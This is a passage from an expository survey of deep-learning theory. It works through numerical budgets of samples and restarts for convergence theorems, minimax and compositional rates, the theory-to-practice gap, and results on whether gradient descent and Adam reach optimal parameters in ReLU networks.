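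Jentzen and Riekert state this version for outputs without noise and gradients computed on all n samples. A more general corollary in the same paper allows noisy outputs and mini-batches and has a slightly smaller right-hand side. They also prove a version for an arbitrary optimization method.

### A complete budget in one dimension

If d = 1, c = 2, and each of the three terms in Jentzen and Riekert's theorem is at most 0.1, then the theorem guarantees an expected L1 distance of at most 0.3 for every target with Λ ≤ 2.

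The first term determines the network's size. The calculation in the section on approximation gave seven layers of weights and six hidden layers of 120 units. This network has 240 + 5 · 14,520 + 121 = 72,961 parameters.

The third term determines the number of samples. Its constant is 4 · 2 · 7 · 121 = 6,776, so the condition is

n^(1/4) ≥ 67,760 · (1 + ln n).

At n = 3.12 × 10²⁶, ln n is 61.0 and both sides are about 4.20 million. The theorem therefore requires about 3 × 10²⁶ samples.

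For the restarts, the numerator of the second term is 7 · 121⁷ · 2⁸, or about 6.8 × 10¹⁷. The exponent of K is 1/204,974, because 2 · 7 · 121² = 204,974. Bringing the term down to 0.1 takes

K = (6.8 × 10¹⁸)^204,974.

The base-10 logarithm of 6.8 × 10¹⁸ is 18.833, and multiplying it by 204,974 gives about 3.86 million. K is therefore about 10 to the power 3.86 million, which would fill more than 1,900 pages at 2,000 digits a page.

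A much simpler method does better with 1,000 samples. It divides [0,1] into 20 equal bins and predicts the average output observed in each bin, or 1/2 if the bin is empty. Within a bin, f varies by at most 2/20 = 0.1, which adds at most 0.01 to the expected squared error. Noise adds at most another 0.01, and empty bins add less than 0.002. The root mean square error is therefore at most about √0.022, or 0.15, whatever the distribution of the inputs.

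In two dimensions, the same budget requires 16 layers of weights and 57,600 units in each hidden layer. The number of samples rises to about 2 × 10³⁹, and the number of restarts to about 10 to the power 8.9 trillion.

### How much of the cost comes from simplification?

The next table compares several versions of the theorems on the same task, with one input and Λ = 2. In each case the expected error is at most 0.3.

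| Version | L | W | Samples | Restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beck and colleagues, converted | 15 | 28 | 1 × 10⁹ | 10^(129,000) |
| Jentzen and Welti | 80 | 80 | 2 × 10³⁰ | 10^(189 million) |
| Jentzen and Riekert, as stated above | 7 | 120 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 10^(3.86 million) |
| Jentzen and Riekert, before simplification | 7 | 60 | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10^(478,000) |
| Jentzen and Riekert, one hidden layer | 2 | 22 | 6 × 10¹³ | 10^(7,864) |

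The fourth row uses the bound that Jentzen and Riekert obtain just after taking roots:

3dΛ/min{2^(L−1), sizes of the hidden layers}^(1/d)
+ 2[L(W + 1)^L c^(L+1)]^(1/2)/K^(1/(2L(W+1)²))
+ [10L(W + 1)^(3/2) ln(4nc²)]^(1/2)/n^(1/4).

This form is harder to read, but it requires about 10¹⁰ times fewer samples than the final form. Part of the reduction comes from the smaller network, but most of it comes from keeping the square roots over L, W and the logarithm.

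The last row is their separate theorem for one-dimensional inputs, which replaces the maximum construction with straight segments. For a hidden layer of W units, the bound is

Λ/(W − 2) + [8(W + 1)²c³]^(1/2)/K^(1/(4(W+1)²)) + [20(W + 1)^(3/2) ln(4nc²)]^(1/2)/n^(1/4).

The changes in slope can be as large as 2Λ, so c must be 4 here instead of 2. Even with the larger c, this version needs far fewer restarts than any other in the table, because the network has only 67 parameters.

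The oldest theorem requires the fewest samples. Beck and colleagues use the exact number of parameters, 4,271, where the later papers would use L(W + 1)² = 12,615 for the same network. They also use Hoeffding's inequality, which gave the strongest generalization bound in the earlier comparison, and they keep ε in the formula instead of simplifying it away. However, their network needs one more layer than there are grid points, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with d.

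Better constants would still leave far too many restarts to run. Using the exact parameter count and the sharper sensitivity bound from the textbook by Jentzen, Kuckuck and von Wurstemberger, described in the previous section, would lower the 10^(478,000) restarts in the fourth row to about 10^(312,000). K is so large because every version in the table relies on a random start landing near the comparison vector.

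### The network has to grow first

A larger network lowers the first term of the bound but raises the other two. For example, halving the first term in the budget above requires 240 units per hidden layer and eight layers of weights. If n and K stay the same, the generalization term rises from 0.1 to 0.23. The optimization term rises from 0.1 to about 3 × 10¹⁸, because the numerator grows and the exponent of K shrinks to 1/929,296.

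The order of the limits therefore matters. If n and K go to infinity for a fixed network, the last two terms vanish and only the approximation term remains. That term also vanishes if the network then grows. But if the network grows first, while n and K stay fixed, the bound goes to infinity.

All three quantities can also grow together if n and K grow fast enough. Lowering each term in the example from 0.1 to 0.05 takes about 2 × 10²⁹ samples, 640 times as many as before. The number of restarts rises to about 10 to the power 22 million.

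For each term to fall to ε, the width W has to grow like ε^(−d). The generalization term is roughly W/n^(1/4), ignoring logarithms, so n has to grow like (W/ε)⁴, or ε^(−4(d+1)). The theorem's exponent of 1/4 holds only for a network of fixed size, and when the network grows with the data, the guaranteed error falls only like n^(−1/(4(d+1))). This is n^(−1/8) for d = 1 and n^(−1/44) for d = 10. In ten dimensions, halving the error therefore takes 2⁴⁴, or about 18 trillion, times as many samples.

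The logarithm of K grows roughly like ε^(−2d), again up to logarithmic factors. In one dimension, halving the error multiplies the number of digits in K by at least four. The increase from 3.86 million to 22 million digits is more than fourfold because the logarithmic factors also grow.

### How the authors judge their rates

Beck and colleagues call their analysis of the speed of convergence "far from optimal" and say it suffers from the curse of dimensionality. They see their main contribution as covering all three errors and combining them into one estimate. In the 2020 preprint, Jentzen and Welti describe their rate as "presumably far from optimal". Jentzen and Riekert call the earlier rate extremely slow and present their result as a partial improvement.

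The abstract of the 2023 journal version by Jentzen and Welti instead describes the rate as "presumably close to optimal in the generality of the framework we consider", though it still suffers from the curse of dimensionality.

Because the framework is so general, a much better rate would need stronger assumptions about both the optimization and the target. The framework includes gradient descent with a step size of zero, which is random search, so no theorem that covers the whole framework can guarantee more than random search achieves. It also includes every Lipschitz target, and by the counting argument in the section on approximation, networks with bounded weights cannot represent all of these without exponential growth in d.

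The new conclusion cannot extend to the constants, however. For the network with L = 3, W = 10 and c = 2 in the section on generalization, the final form of Jentzen and Welti's bound required about a million times as many samples as the bound of Beck and colleagues for the same network class. The conclusion also doesn't apply to gradient descent with a sensible step size. A theorem about that method could use the decrease in empirical risk during training, which the present framework leaves out because it has to allow for steps that don't reduce that risk.

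## How fast could the error fall if training were perfect?

Random restarts required by far the most computation in the previous section. Suppose that training always returns the empirical risk minimizer, so the optimization error is zero. The approximation and generalization errors remain, and the best network size balances the two.

### Choosing the network size

Jiao and colleagues work out this compromise for ReLU networks of fixed depth and targets of smoothness β ≥ 1. Up to constants and logarithms, the approximation error is at most W^(−4β/d), the square of the (WL)^(−2β/d) rate in the section on approximation. The pseudo-dimension bound limits the expected generalization error to at most about W/√n. It does not depend on the size of the weights, so the proof can use a more efficient construction than the maximum of tents without tracking how large the construction's weights become.

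The sum W^(−4β/d) + W/√n is close to its minimum when the two terms are equal. This happens at W = n^(d/(2(4β+d))), and the overall error then falls like

n^(−2β/(4β+d)).

For β = 1, d = 10 and a million samples, ignoring constants and logarithms, a network of width W has an approximation term of W^(−0.4) and a generalization term of W/1,000. A width of 10 gives 0.40 + 0.01 = 0.41, and a width of 1,000 gives 0.06 + 1 = 1.06. The best width is 72, which gives 0.18 + 0.07 = 0.25. With 100 million samples, the best width is 374 and the sum is 0.13.

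### Why 1/√n is wasteful for squared error

Much of the gap between a network's empirical and true risk comes from noise in the outputs, which affects all networks in a similar way. Choosing between networks requires only the differences between their risks, which can be estimated much more accurately than the risks themselves.

To see this, compare a function g with the target on one sample:

h = (g(X) − Y)² − (f(X) − Y)² = (g(X) − f(X)) · (g(X) + f(X) − 2Y).

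The mean of h is the overall error of g, which we call r. All values lie in [0,1], so the last factor is at most 2 in size, and therefore

E[h²] ≤ 4r.

The closer g is to the target, the less h varies. The average of h over n samples has a standard deviation of at most 2√(r/n). With 10,000 samples and r = 0.0001, this bound is 0.0002, while the general bound for a single risk is 0.005.

For g to have an empirical risk as low as the target's, the average of h must fall at least r below its mean. The typical fluctuation is at most 2√(r/n), so this is unlikely unless r is below about 4/n, which is of order 1/n.

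Bernstein's inequality, a version of Hoeffding's that takes the variance into account, makes this precise. The probability that a fixed function with overall error r has an empirical risk no higher than that of the target f is at most exp(−nr/10). If the class consists of f and a million other functions, the union bound shows that about 18,000 samples are enough for the empirical risk minimizer to have an overall error below 0.01 with 99% probability. Hoeffding's inequality gives 370,000. For an error below 0.001, Bernstein's inequality gives 184,000 samples and Hoeffding's gives 37 million.

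The bound E[h²] ≤ 4r relies on squared error and bounded values. For the Deep Ritz method, Jiao and colleagues note that a similar bound needs extra control over the solution and the candidate networks.

### The localization argument

A network class is infinite and usually does not contain f. The proof therefore sorts the networks into shells by their overall error: from r₀ to 2r₀, from 2r₀ to 4r₀, and so on. Let H be the logarithm of the number of balls needed to cover the class. In the shell where the error is about r, the average of h differs from its mean by at most a constant times

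√(rH/n) + H/n.

If r₀ is a large enough multiple of H/n, this is less than half of r in every shell, so a network far from the target cannot appear to be a good one. The asymmetric inequality uses this effect.

Two details complete the argument. Bousquet's inequality extends Bernstein's from one function to the largest deviation in a shell. The proof also allows a smaller failure probability for each further shell, so that the probabilities add up to at most δ. The result holds for every network in the class at once, with probability at least 1 − δ:

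‖N_θ − f‖² ≤ 2[Rₙ(θ) − Rₙ(f)] + C · (H + ln(1/δ))/n,

where Rₙ(f) is the empirical risk of the target itself and C is a constant. (With a fine enough cover, the rounding error is also of order 1/n.)

For ReLU networks of fixed depth, H is about W², up to logarithms. The generalization term is therefore W²/n instead of W/√n. Balancing it against W^(−4β/d) gives W = n^(d/(2(2β+d))) and an overall error that falls like

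n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

In the example with a million samples, the best width rises from 72 to 162, and the sum falls from 0.25 to 0.16.

The next table shows how much more data it takes to halve the root of the overall error for Lipschitz targets (β = 1).

| Bound | Overall error falls like | Factor in n, d = 1 | Factor in n, d = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jentzen and Riekert, with enough restarts | n^(−1/(2(d+1))) | 256 | 18 trillion |
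| Perfect training, without localization | n^(−2/(4+d)) | 32 | 16,384 |
| Perfect training, with localization | n^(−2/(2+d)) | 8 | 4,096 |

Localization saves a factor of four in both cases. The much larger saving in ten dimensions comes from using smaller networks to reach the same accuracy.

### Why no estimator can do better

The minimax rate for targets of smoothness β is n^(−2β/(2β+d)). Charles Stone proved in 1982 that no estimator, whether or not it uses a neural network, can guarantee a faster rate.

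The proof uses a construction like the up-or-down tents in the section on approximation. Each of mᵈ cells is either flat or contains a bump of height about m^(−β), which is just low enough for the function to keep smoothness β. An estimator that gets a constant fraction of the cells wrong has a squared error of about m^(−2β).

With β = 1, d = 10, m = 10 and a trillion samples, there are ten billion cells with about 100 samples each, and the bumps are about 0.1 high. If the noise has standard deviation 1, the average of the 100 samples in a cell also has an error of about 0.1. The estimator therefore cannot reliably detect which cells contain bumps, and its squared error is of order 0.01.

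Jiao and colleagues turn this into a proof with Fano's inequality, which limits how often any method can identify one of many candidates from limited information. They select a subfamily of bump patterns that differ from one another in a constant fraction of the cells. The logarithm of its size is still of order mᵈ. Each sample gives information of order m^(−2β) about which pattern is the true one, so n samples together give at most about n · m^(−2β). If this is well below mᵈ, every method often picks the wrong pattern. Choosing m of order n^(1/(2β+d)) meets this condition, and the resulting error is m^(−2β) = n^(−2β/(2β+d)).

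This proof assumes Gaussian noise, while the upper bound above assumes bounded noise. The same construction works for outputs that are 0 or 1 with mean f(X), so the limit also applies to the bounded setting.

For a Lipschitz target in ten dimensions, the error falls like n^(−2/12) = n^(−1/6), so reducing it tenfold takes a million times as much data. A better proof or optimizer cannot change this exponent, because the hardest targets in the class determine it. Improving it requires a stronger assumption about the target or the inputs. If the target has smoothness β = 5, for example, the rate is n^(−1/2), and a tenfold reduction takes 100 times as much data.

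### Targets built from functions of few variables

Many functions of ten variables are combinations of simpler ones. *Beyond Consistency* (2026), a paper on survival analysis, gives this example:

f(x) = g(h₁(k₁(x₁, x₂), k₂(x₃, x₄, x₅)), h₂(k₃(x₆, x₇), k₄(x₈, x₉, x₁₀))).

No component takes more than three inputs. In *Nonparametric regression using deep neural networks with ReLU activation function*, Schmidt-Hieber (2017) proves that deep networks can benefit from such a structure even when it is not known in advance. If all components are Lipschitz, the largest number of inputs to any component, 3, replaces 10 in the exponent. The rate then improves from n^(−1/6) to n^(−2/5), up to logarithmic factors, so reducing the error tenfold takes about 316 times as much data instead of a million times as much.

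In general, the target applies functions g₀, g₁, …, g_q one after another. The components of gᵢ have smoothness βᵢ and depend on at most tᵢ variables each. Later functions can magnify earlier errors. For instance, the square root can turn an error of 0.0001 into one of 0.01. Schmidt-Hieber therefore defines an effective smoothness,

βᵢ* = βᵢ · min(βᵢ₊₁, 1) · … · min(β_q, 1),

so a Lipschitz function followed by a square root counts as having smoothness 1/2. The slowest component determines the rate:

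φₙ = max over i of n^(−2βᵢ*/(2βᵢ* + tᵢ)).

He also proves that no estimator can improve on φₙ, provided that no component takes more inputs than the original function takes or any earlier stage outputs.

In the extreme case of an additive target, f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), each fᵢ takes one variable and the final sum is perfectly smooth, so for Lipschitz fᵢ the rate is n^(−2/3) in every dimension. Some older methods do not adapt in this way. For targets of the form h(x₁ + … + x_d) with h Lipschitz, Schmidt-Hieber shows that estimators based on wavelet series, a standard tool in statistics, cannot converge faster than n^(−2/(2+d)). In ten dimensions that is n^(−1/6) again, compared with n^(−2/3) for networks.

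His theorem does not assume perfect training. It contains a term Δₙ, the expected difference between the trained network's empirical risk and the lowest empirical risk in the class. For networks with L of order log n, there are two cases:

- If Δₙ is at most a constant times φₙ log³ n, the overall error is at most another constant times φₙ log³ n.
- If Δₙ is larger than that, the overall error is of the same order as Δₙ, both from above and from below.

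In the second case, the lower bound implies that a network with a large optimization error is far from the target. In the inequalities of the earlier sections, a large optimization error only makes the guarantee worse. In the wave example, training all the way to the minimizer slightly increased the overall error, which is compatible with the lower bound because such differences fall under the first case.

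### Fully connected networks and recent refinements

Schmidt-Hieber's networks may have more parameters than there are samples, but they are sparse, with at most about nφₙ log n nonzero parameters. The theorem doesn't specify which parameters are nonzero, so finding an exact minimizer would also require searching over all possible patterns of connections.

Kohler and Langer (2019), in *On the rate of convergence of fully connected deep neural network regression*, show that sparsity is unnecessary. A component with smoothness p and K inputs has rate n^(−2p/(2p+K)), and the slowest component again determines the overall rate. The network can have about log n layers and a width that grows with n, or a fixed width and a depth that grows with n. All components must be Lipschitz or smoother. The right network size depends on p and K, which are usually unknown, so they suggest training networks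 of several sizes on part of the data and using the rest to choose among them.

However, the rate is not very informative at realistic sample sizes. The bound includes a factor of (ln n)⁶, which is about 7 million for a million samples. In the ten-variable example with Lipschitz components, n^(−2/5)(ln n)⁶ falls below 1 only at about 10²⁷ samples, even with the constant in front set to 1. The networks are also large, and the wide construction uses at least 36,864 units per layer for a single Lipschitz component of three variables. Kohler and Langer say they did not try to keep these constants small.

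*Optimal Approximation of Smooth Functions by ReLU Neural Networks* (Nagler, 2026) removes the logarithmic factors for targets of smoothness β without compositional structure. The overall error is at most a constant times n^(−2β/(2β+d)) for fully connected networks with bounded weights and any input distribution. The constant depends on β, d and the noise level.

The logarithms came from how networks store a function. The usual construction cuts the cube into cells and stores each cell's polynomial coefficients as digits in the weights. With k cells along each axis, each coefficient takes about log k digits if stored separately. But the coefficients of a smooth function change little from one cell to the next, so Nagler stores their higher-order differences instead, using one digit for each.

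Other work from 2026 extends the conditions under which fast rates hold:

- Nagler and Langer (2026), in *Optimal neural network approximation of smooth compositional functions*, combine compositional targets with inputs that lie on or near a low-dimensional set, and they allow this for the intermediate results as well as for the original inputs. For Lipschitz functions on a two-dimensional surface in a ten-dimensional cube, 2 takes the place of 10 in the exponent, which gives n^(−1/2).
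- *Approximation and learning of anisotropic and mixed smooth functions* (2026) proves near-minimax rates for fully connected networks when the target is smoother in some directions than in others.
- *A Function-Space Dichotomy for Compositional Learning* (2026) considers composed functions of a point on a circle. For fixed depth and width, the minimax error falls like 1/n up to a logarithm. The upper and lower bounds still differ by a factor equal to the depth.

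### Good approximation does not guarantee good estimates

The minimax rates above assume that the target is smooth. Assuming instead that small networks approximate the target well does not guarantee that a moderate number of samples is enough to find it, as *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning* (Grohs and Voigtlaender, 2021) shows.

The functions considered here are those that networks with N nonzero weights can approximate to within N^(−α), for every N. An algorithm may evaluate the function at m points of its choice, without noise, and process the results in any way. If the networks can have at least three layers, the largest error over all inputs cannot fall faster than m^(−1/d), where d is the input dimension, however large α is.

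For example, when d = 10, α = 2, and the networks have at most four layers and bounded weights, reducing the approximation error tenfold takes about three times as many weights. But the best possible rate from samples is m^(−1/20), so the same reduction in the estimation error takes 10²⁰ times as many samples. This gap arises because a small network can produce a narrow peak, which an algorithm cannot detect if all its samples miss it. Polynomials do not have this gap, because algorithms based on samples can match the approximation rate for the classical smoothness classes that polynomials approximate well.

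The limit is much less strict for the root-mean-square error, because a narrow peak contributes little to an average. The best rate is then no faster than m^(−3/2), or m^(−1/2) for networks of unlimited depth. When α is large, some algorithm achieves a rate close to m^(−1/2) in every dimension, although Grohs and Voigtlaender point out that it may not be efficient. *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (2025) extends the analysis to neural operators, which map functions to functions.

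These limits hold for the worst target in a very large class, when nothing else is known about the target. They are consistent with Schmidt-Hieber's theorem, whose assumptions rule out arbitrarily sharp peaks. But they mean that an approximation rate alone is not enough to determine how much data a network needs, even if training is perfect.

### The missing algorithm

The rates for perfect training also don't show how to find the minimizer. Kohler and Langer include a short Python program that trains one of their networks with Adam, a common variant of stochastic gradient descent. But their theorem applies to a network with the lowest or very nearly the lowest empirical risk, and nothing guarantees that the program returns one.

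Nagler allows the empirical risk to exceed its minimum by up to n^(−2β/(2β+d)), which is 0.1 for a million samples when β = 1 and d = 10. But this tolerance shrinks as n grows, and he gives no algorithm guaranteed to meet it.

Schmidt-Hieber leaves open how large Δₙ is for stochastic gradient descent. If Δₙ stayed at 0.01 for every n, his lower bound would keep the overall error above a fixed positive level, however much data there was. He sketches a possible approach based on a heuristic comparison with spin glasses, which are disordered magnets studied in physics. The comparison suggests that the empirical risk at every local minimum lies in a band just above the global minimum. If someone proved this, the width of the band would bound Δₙ for any method that reaches a local minimum.

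## Does gradient descent reach the best parameters?

The answer depends on the network. Some theorems show that gradient descent almost certainly misses the lowest empirical risk for networks that are extremely deep for their width, or that cannot fit the training data exactly. Others show that gradient descent approaches this minimum exponentially fast for very wide networks that can fit every training example.

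### Inactive layers

Suppose every weight and bias in some hidden layer after the first is negative. This layer's inputs come out of a ReLU, so none of them is negative. Each unit therefore computes a negative number, which its ReLU replaces with 0. The next layer receives only zeros, whatever the network's input, so the network's output is constant.

Gradient descent cannot repair this, because a small change to the parameters of the inactive layer, or of any layer before it, leaves the output unchanged. The gradient for these parameters is therefore zero, and gradient descent never changes them. The biases of later layers can still change, but this only changes the constant that the network outputs, so training can get no closer to the target than the best constant function is.

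Cheridito, Jentzen and Rossmannek (2020), in *Non-convergence of stochastic gradient descent in the training of deep neural networks*, calculate how often this happens. A starting parameter drawn uniformly from [−c, c] is negative with probability 1/2. If all hidden layers have W units, each of the L − 2 layers in question has W(W + 1) parameters, so it starts inactive with probability 2^(−W(W+1)). Training fails completely if all K restarts begin with an inactive layer, and therefore

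E|N_θ̂(X) − f(X)| ≥ [1 − (1 − 2^(−W(W+1)))^(L−2)]ᴷ · (smallest E|b − f(X)| over constants b).

The bound holds for any number of samples, any number of gradient steps and any step sizes.

With two units per layer, a layer starts inactive with probability 1/64. A network with L = 300 therefore has a 99.1% chance of starting with at least one inactive layer. Even with 74 restarts, the probability that every run starts this way is above 1/2. In that case, no run can approximate the wave better than the best constant, whose L1 distance from it is 0.159, so the expected distance is at least 0.08. The number of restarts needed to bring the probability that every run has an inactive layer at the start below 1/2 doubles with every 44 additional layers.

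These networks are unusual, however. The network in the one-dimensional budget, from the section on combining the bounds, had seven layers of weights and 120 units per hidden layer. The chance that one of its layers starts inactive is below 10^(−4,370). With ten units per layer, L would have to be around 10³³ before inactive layers became likely. Cheridito and colleagues note that, for a fixed depth and a fixed total number of hidden units, layers of equal size minimize this risk.

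The bound of Jentzen and Welti fails if the network grows before n and K do, but that could just be a weakness of the bound. The theorem of Cheridito and colleagues matters mainly because it shows that the order of limits can affect the error itself. For any fixed K, there are networks with arbitrarily many layers and arbitrarily wide layers whose expected error stays close to that of the best constant function, however large n and T are. The depth of these networks grows much faster than their width.

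### Missing the lowest empirical risk

A few inactive units do much less damage than an inactive layer, but they are far more common. Hannibal, Jentzen and Do (2024), in *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning*, show that they are enough to keep training from the exact minimum. Let θ_t be the parameters after t steps of a single run. For a sequence of ReLU networks whose number of parameters goes to infinity,

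P(lowest Rₙ(θ_t) over all steps t > lowest Rₙ(θ) over all θ) → 1.

"Lowest" means the infimum here, because nobody knows whether deep ReLU networks always have a minimizer. The parameters θ on the right can be of any size, and the outputs are not clipped. The theorem has four main assumptions:

- No two training inputs are equal.
- With probability tending to 1, the lowest empirical risk is above zero, so no network of the given architecture comes arbitrarily close to fitting the data exactly.
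- Some function of the first hidden layer's size, which may grow as fast as one likes, limits the size of the other layers.
- The starting parameters are independent and have the same distribution up to scaling, with a density that is positive around zero. The biases must not be vanishingly small compared with the first layer's weights. Normal and uniform starting values qualify, but biases that all start at exactly zero do not.

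The proof looks at units in the first hidden layer that output 0 for every input in the cube. Such a unit has zero gradient, so it stays inactive. If at least three units are inactive, the network is wasting parameters that could lower its empirical risk. In one dimension, three units can form a narrow tent around a single training input Xᵢ,

ReLU(x − Xᵢ + h) − 2ReLU(x − Xᵢ) + ReLU(x − Xᵢ − h),

which is zero at all the other training inputs if h is small enough. Adding a multiple of this tent to the output corrects the error at Xᵢ and changes no other prediction. The network with inactive units therefore cannot have the lowest empirical risk, unless that risk is zero.

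In one dimension, a unit with uniform starting parameters is inactive on the whole interval with probability 3/8. The wave network has ten units, so at least three are inactive in 79% of runs. With 50 units, the chance of having fewer than three is about 3 × 10⁻⁸. In general, if a starting parameter is negative with probability q and w₁ is the size of the first hidden layer, the probability of reaching the lowest empirical risk is at most

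min{e^(−ρw₁)/ρ, (1 − q^(W(W+1)))^(L−2)},

where the constant ρ > 0 does not depend on the size of the network. This bound assumes that the lowest empirical risk is always positive. By the union bound, K restarts multiply it by at most K, so restarts help only if their number grows exponentially with w₁ or L.

The constant ρ can be tiny when the input has many dimensions. The chance that a unit is inactive on the whole cube falls to about 1% in ten dimensions and 10⁻²⁴ in a hundred. But a unit is more likely to get stuck than these figures suggest, because it only has to be inactive on all the training inputs. For 1,000 random inputs from the hundred-dimensional cube, the chance of this is roughly 3%.

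The theorem covers stochastic gradient descent with any step sizes, as well as the momentum, Nesterov, Adagrad, RMSprop, Adam, Adamax, AMSGrad and Nadam optimizers. All of these leave a parameter unchanged if its gradient has always been zero. The theorem does not cover AdamW, which also shrinks the weights at every step. But shrinking all of an inactive unit's parameters by the same positive factor would keep it inactive, so AdamW does not obviously avoid the problem.

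### How much does missing the minimum cost?

Hannibal and colleagues prove that the empirical risk stays strictly above its minimum, but they do not estimate by how much. They stress that training may still succeed by converging to a risk slightly above that minimum.

For a network with one hidden layer, the tent argument gives a lower bound on the gap between the empirical risk Rₙ(θ) and its minimum. At least one sample has a squared error no smaller than the average, Rₙ(θ), so removing that error lowers the risk by at least Rₙ(θ)/n. The wave network trained on 100 points had an empirical risk of 0.0525, so if three of its units were inactive, that risk would be at least 0.0005 above the minimum. This bound shrinks as n grows, but the actual gap may be much larger.

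Such a shortfall does not necessarily increase the overall error. In the earlier example, the trained network was closer to the target than the empirical risk minimizer, which had fitted more of the noise.

### Missing the lowest true risk

Low empirical risk is only a means to low true risk, so it is more relevant to ask whether training reaches the lowest true risk in the class. Do, Jentzen and Riekert (2025), in *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization*, show that for every fixed architecture, training has a positive probability of not reaching it. The true risk therefore does not converge in probability to its lowest value, however long training lasts. For very deep networks, the probability of not reaching this value tends to 1.

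The proof again uses inactive layers. A network with an inactive layer outputs a constant, so its true risk never falls below that of the best constant. The proof works for any activation that is constant on some interval, including ReLU, powers of ReLU and clipping. The optimizers it covers include Adadelta, which the 2024 theorem leaves out. The target must not be constant, since a network with an inactive layer can represent a constant. For constant targets, *Convergence proof for stochastic gradient descent* (2021) gives a positive result for ReLU networks.

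Here the shortfall can be large, but its probability may be very small. All ten units of the wave network start inactive in about one run in 18,000. Such a run returns a constant, so its true risk is at least 3/32, compared with a noise floor of 1/16. Two independent runs both start this way with probability of about one in 330 million. This theorem is compatible with training that almost always works for a network of ordinary shape.

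Hannibal and colleagues cite an earlier result from their group for networks with one hidden layer. Under additional assumptions on the target and the input distribution, the probability of missing the lowest true risk tends to 1 as the width grows.

### Convergence to critical points

Training that does not reach a global minimum may still converge to a critical point, where the gradient is zero. *Unified convergence analysis for gradient descent optimization methods* (Ibragimov and Jentzen, 2026) proves this convergence for Adam and ten other optimizers, assuming that the parameters stay bounded, each step uses the gradient on the full training set, and the activation is analytic. Softplus and GELU are analytic, smooth relatives of ReLU with no flat piece, so the inactive layers described above cannot occur with them.

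The step size at step t must be of order t^(−ν) with 3/4 < ν ≤ 1. After T steps, the empirical risk differs from its limit by at most a constant divided by

1 + 2^(−ν) + … + T^(−ν).

For ν = 0.8 this sum grows like T^(0.2), so reducing the bound tenfold takes 100,000 times as many steps. The constant can differ from run to run. In general, the step sizes have to decrease. *Non-convergence of Adam and other adaptive stochastic gradient descent optimization methods* (2024) shows that Adam fails to converge to any point if its step sizes stay above a fixed positive level.

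*Convergence of stochastic gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (Nguegnang, Bah and colleagues, 2026) proves that stochastic gradient descent with mini-batches almost surely converges to the set of critical points. The result applies to deep networks with no activation function, which can represent only linear functions, and to a loss that includes a regularization term.

Neither result bounds the optimization error, because a critical point can be a local minimum or saddle point with much higher empirical risk than the comparison network.

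### Geometric decay in very wide networks

To rule out poor critical points, a proof has to show that the gradient stays large whenever the empirical risk is high. For very wide networks, the tangent kernel provides this. Let g(x) be the gradient of the network's output at x with respect to its D parameters. On the training inputs, the tangent kernel is the n × n matrix H with entries

Hᵢⱼ = g(Xᵢ) · g(Xⱼ)/n.

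An entry is large if a parameter change that raises the prediction at Xᵢ also raises it at Xⱼ. Suppose that the smallest eigenvalue of H is at least λ > 0 throughout training, and let eᵢ = N_θ(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ be the error on sample i. The gradient of the empirical risk is (2/n) · Σᵢ eᵢg(Xᵢ), so its squared length is

‖∇Rₙ(θ)‖² = (4/n) · Σᵢ Σⱼ eᵢHᵢⱼeⱼ ≥ (4λ/n) · Σᵢ eᵢ² = 4λRₙ(θ).

This is a case of the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality, under which the squared gradient norm is at least a constant multiple of the gap between the current risk and the lowest risk. The gradient can therefore be zero only where the empirical risk is zero.

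For a smooth empirical risk and a small enough step size η, one step of gradient descent lowers the risk by at least (η/2)‖∇Rₙ(θ_t)‖². (ReLU networks have kinks, so they need a separate argument here.) Combining the two inequalities gives

Rₙ(θ_{t+1}) ≤ Rₙ(θ_t) − (η/2) · 4λRₙ(θ_t) = (1 − 2λη)Rₙ(θ_t),

and after T steps

Rₙ(θ_T) ≤ (1 − 2λη)ᵀ Rₙ(θ₀).

If 2λη = 0.01, the risk at least halves every 69 steps and falls by a factor of at least 100 in 459 steps. With random search, halving the optimization bound for the 31-parameter wave network took two billion times as many restarts.

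The assumption that λ stays positive while the parameters move still needs justification. Fast decay helps because it limits how far they can move. With very small steps, √Rₙ falls by at least √λ for each unit of distance the parameters travel, so their whole path is no longer than √(Rₙ(θ₀)/λ). If Rₙ(θ₀) and λ are both 0.1, this bound is 1. For a million parameters, that means a root-mean-square change of at most 0.001 per parameter. In a sufficiently wide network with suitable scaling and starting parameters, the kernel barely changes over such a distance, so λ keeps its lower bound. Jiao and colleagues list several analyses that use this approach.

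The assumption that λ is positive also separates these results from the negative ones. H has rank at most D, so λ can be positive only if the network has at least as many parameters as there are samples. The wave network has 31 parameters and 100 samples, so its λ cannot be positive. If a layer is inactive, g(x) is the same for every input, so H has rank 1 and λ is zero whenever there are two or more samples. If λ stays positive, the empirical risk goes to zero, which the theorem of Hannibal and colleagues assumes does not happen. A wide network may still have thousands of inactive units, but the others can fit the data.

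λ is usually small when two inputs are close together, because their gradients g(x) are then nearly equal and the kernel has an eigenvalue near zero. Among 100 random points in [0,1], the closest two are typically about 0.0001 apart. The decay is still geometric, but it can be very slow. With noisy data, an empirical risk of zero means that the network has fitted all the noise, so the decay alone does not bound the overall error.

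Most of this theory concerns gradient descent and its stochastic version. Global convergence guarantees for Adam are still limited, particularly with random mini-batches, according to *On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Adam for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026), which studies Adam on two-layer networks.

### Wide networks whose features change

When the parameters barely move, the network behaves like its linear approximation around the starting point,

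N_θ(x) ≈ N_θ₀(x) + g₀(x) · (θ − θ₀),

where g₀(x) is the gradient at the start. Training then only finds weights for the fixed features in g₀(x) and does not learn new ones. Whether this happens depends on the scaling of the output as well as on the width, as Jiao and colleagues point out. If we multiply the output by 100, the parameters have to move only about a hundredth as far to change the predictions by the same amount.

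Mean-field analyses use a scaling under which the features do change. They write a network with one hidden layer as an average over its units,

N_θ(x) = (1/W) · [a₁ReLU(w₁ · x + b₁) + … + a_W ReLU(w_W · x + b_W)].

If every unit's parameters move by a small amount δ, this average changes by an amount of order δ, however wide the network is. The network therefore can't learn much unless its units' parameters change substantially. If the sum over units is scaled by 1/√W instead of 1/W, where W is the width, small changes that all push the output in the same direction add up to about δ√W. At a width of 10,000, parameter changes of about 0.01 are enough to change the output by about 1.

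The average over units depends only on how their parameters (a, w, b) are distributed, not on their order. As the width goes to infinity, training follows an equation for how this distribution changes. In many cases the equation is a gradient flow, which at each moment moves the distribution in the direction that lowers the risk fastest relative to how far the units travel.

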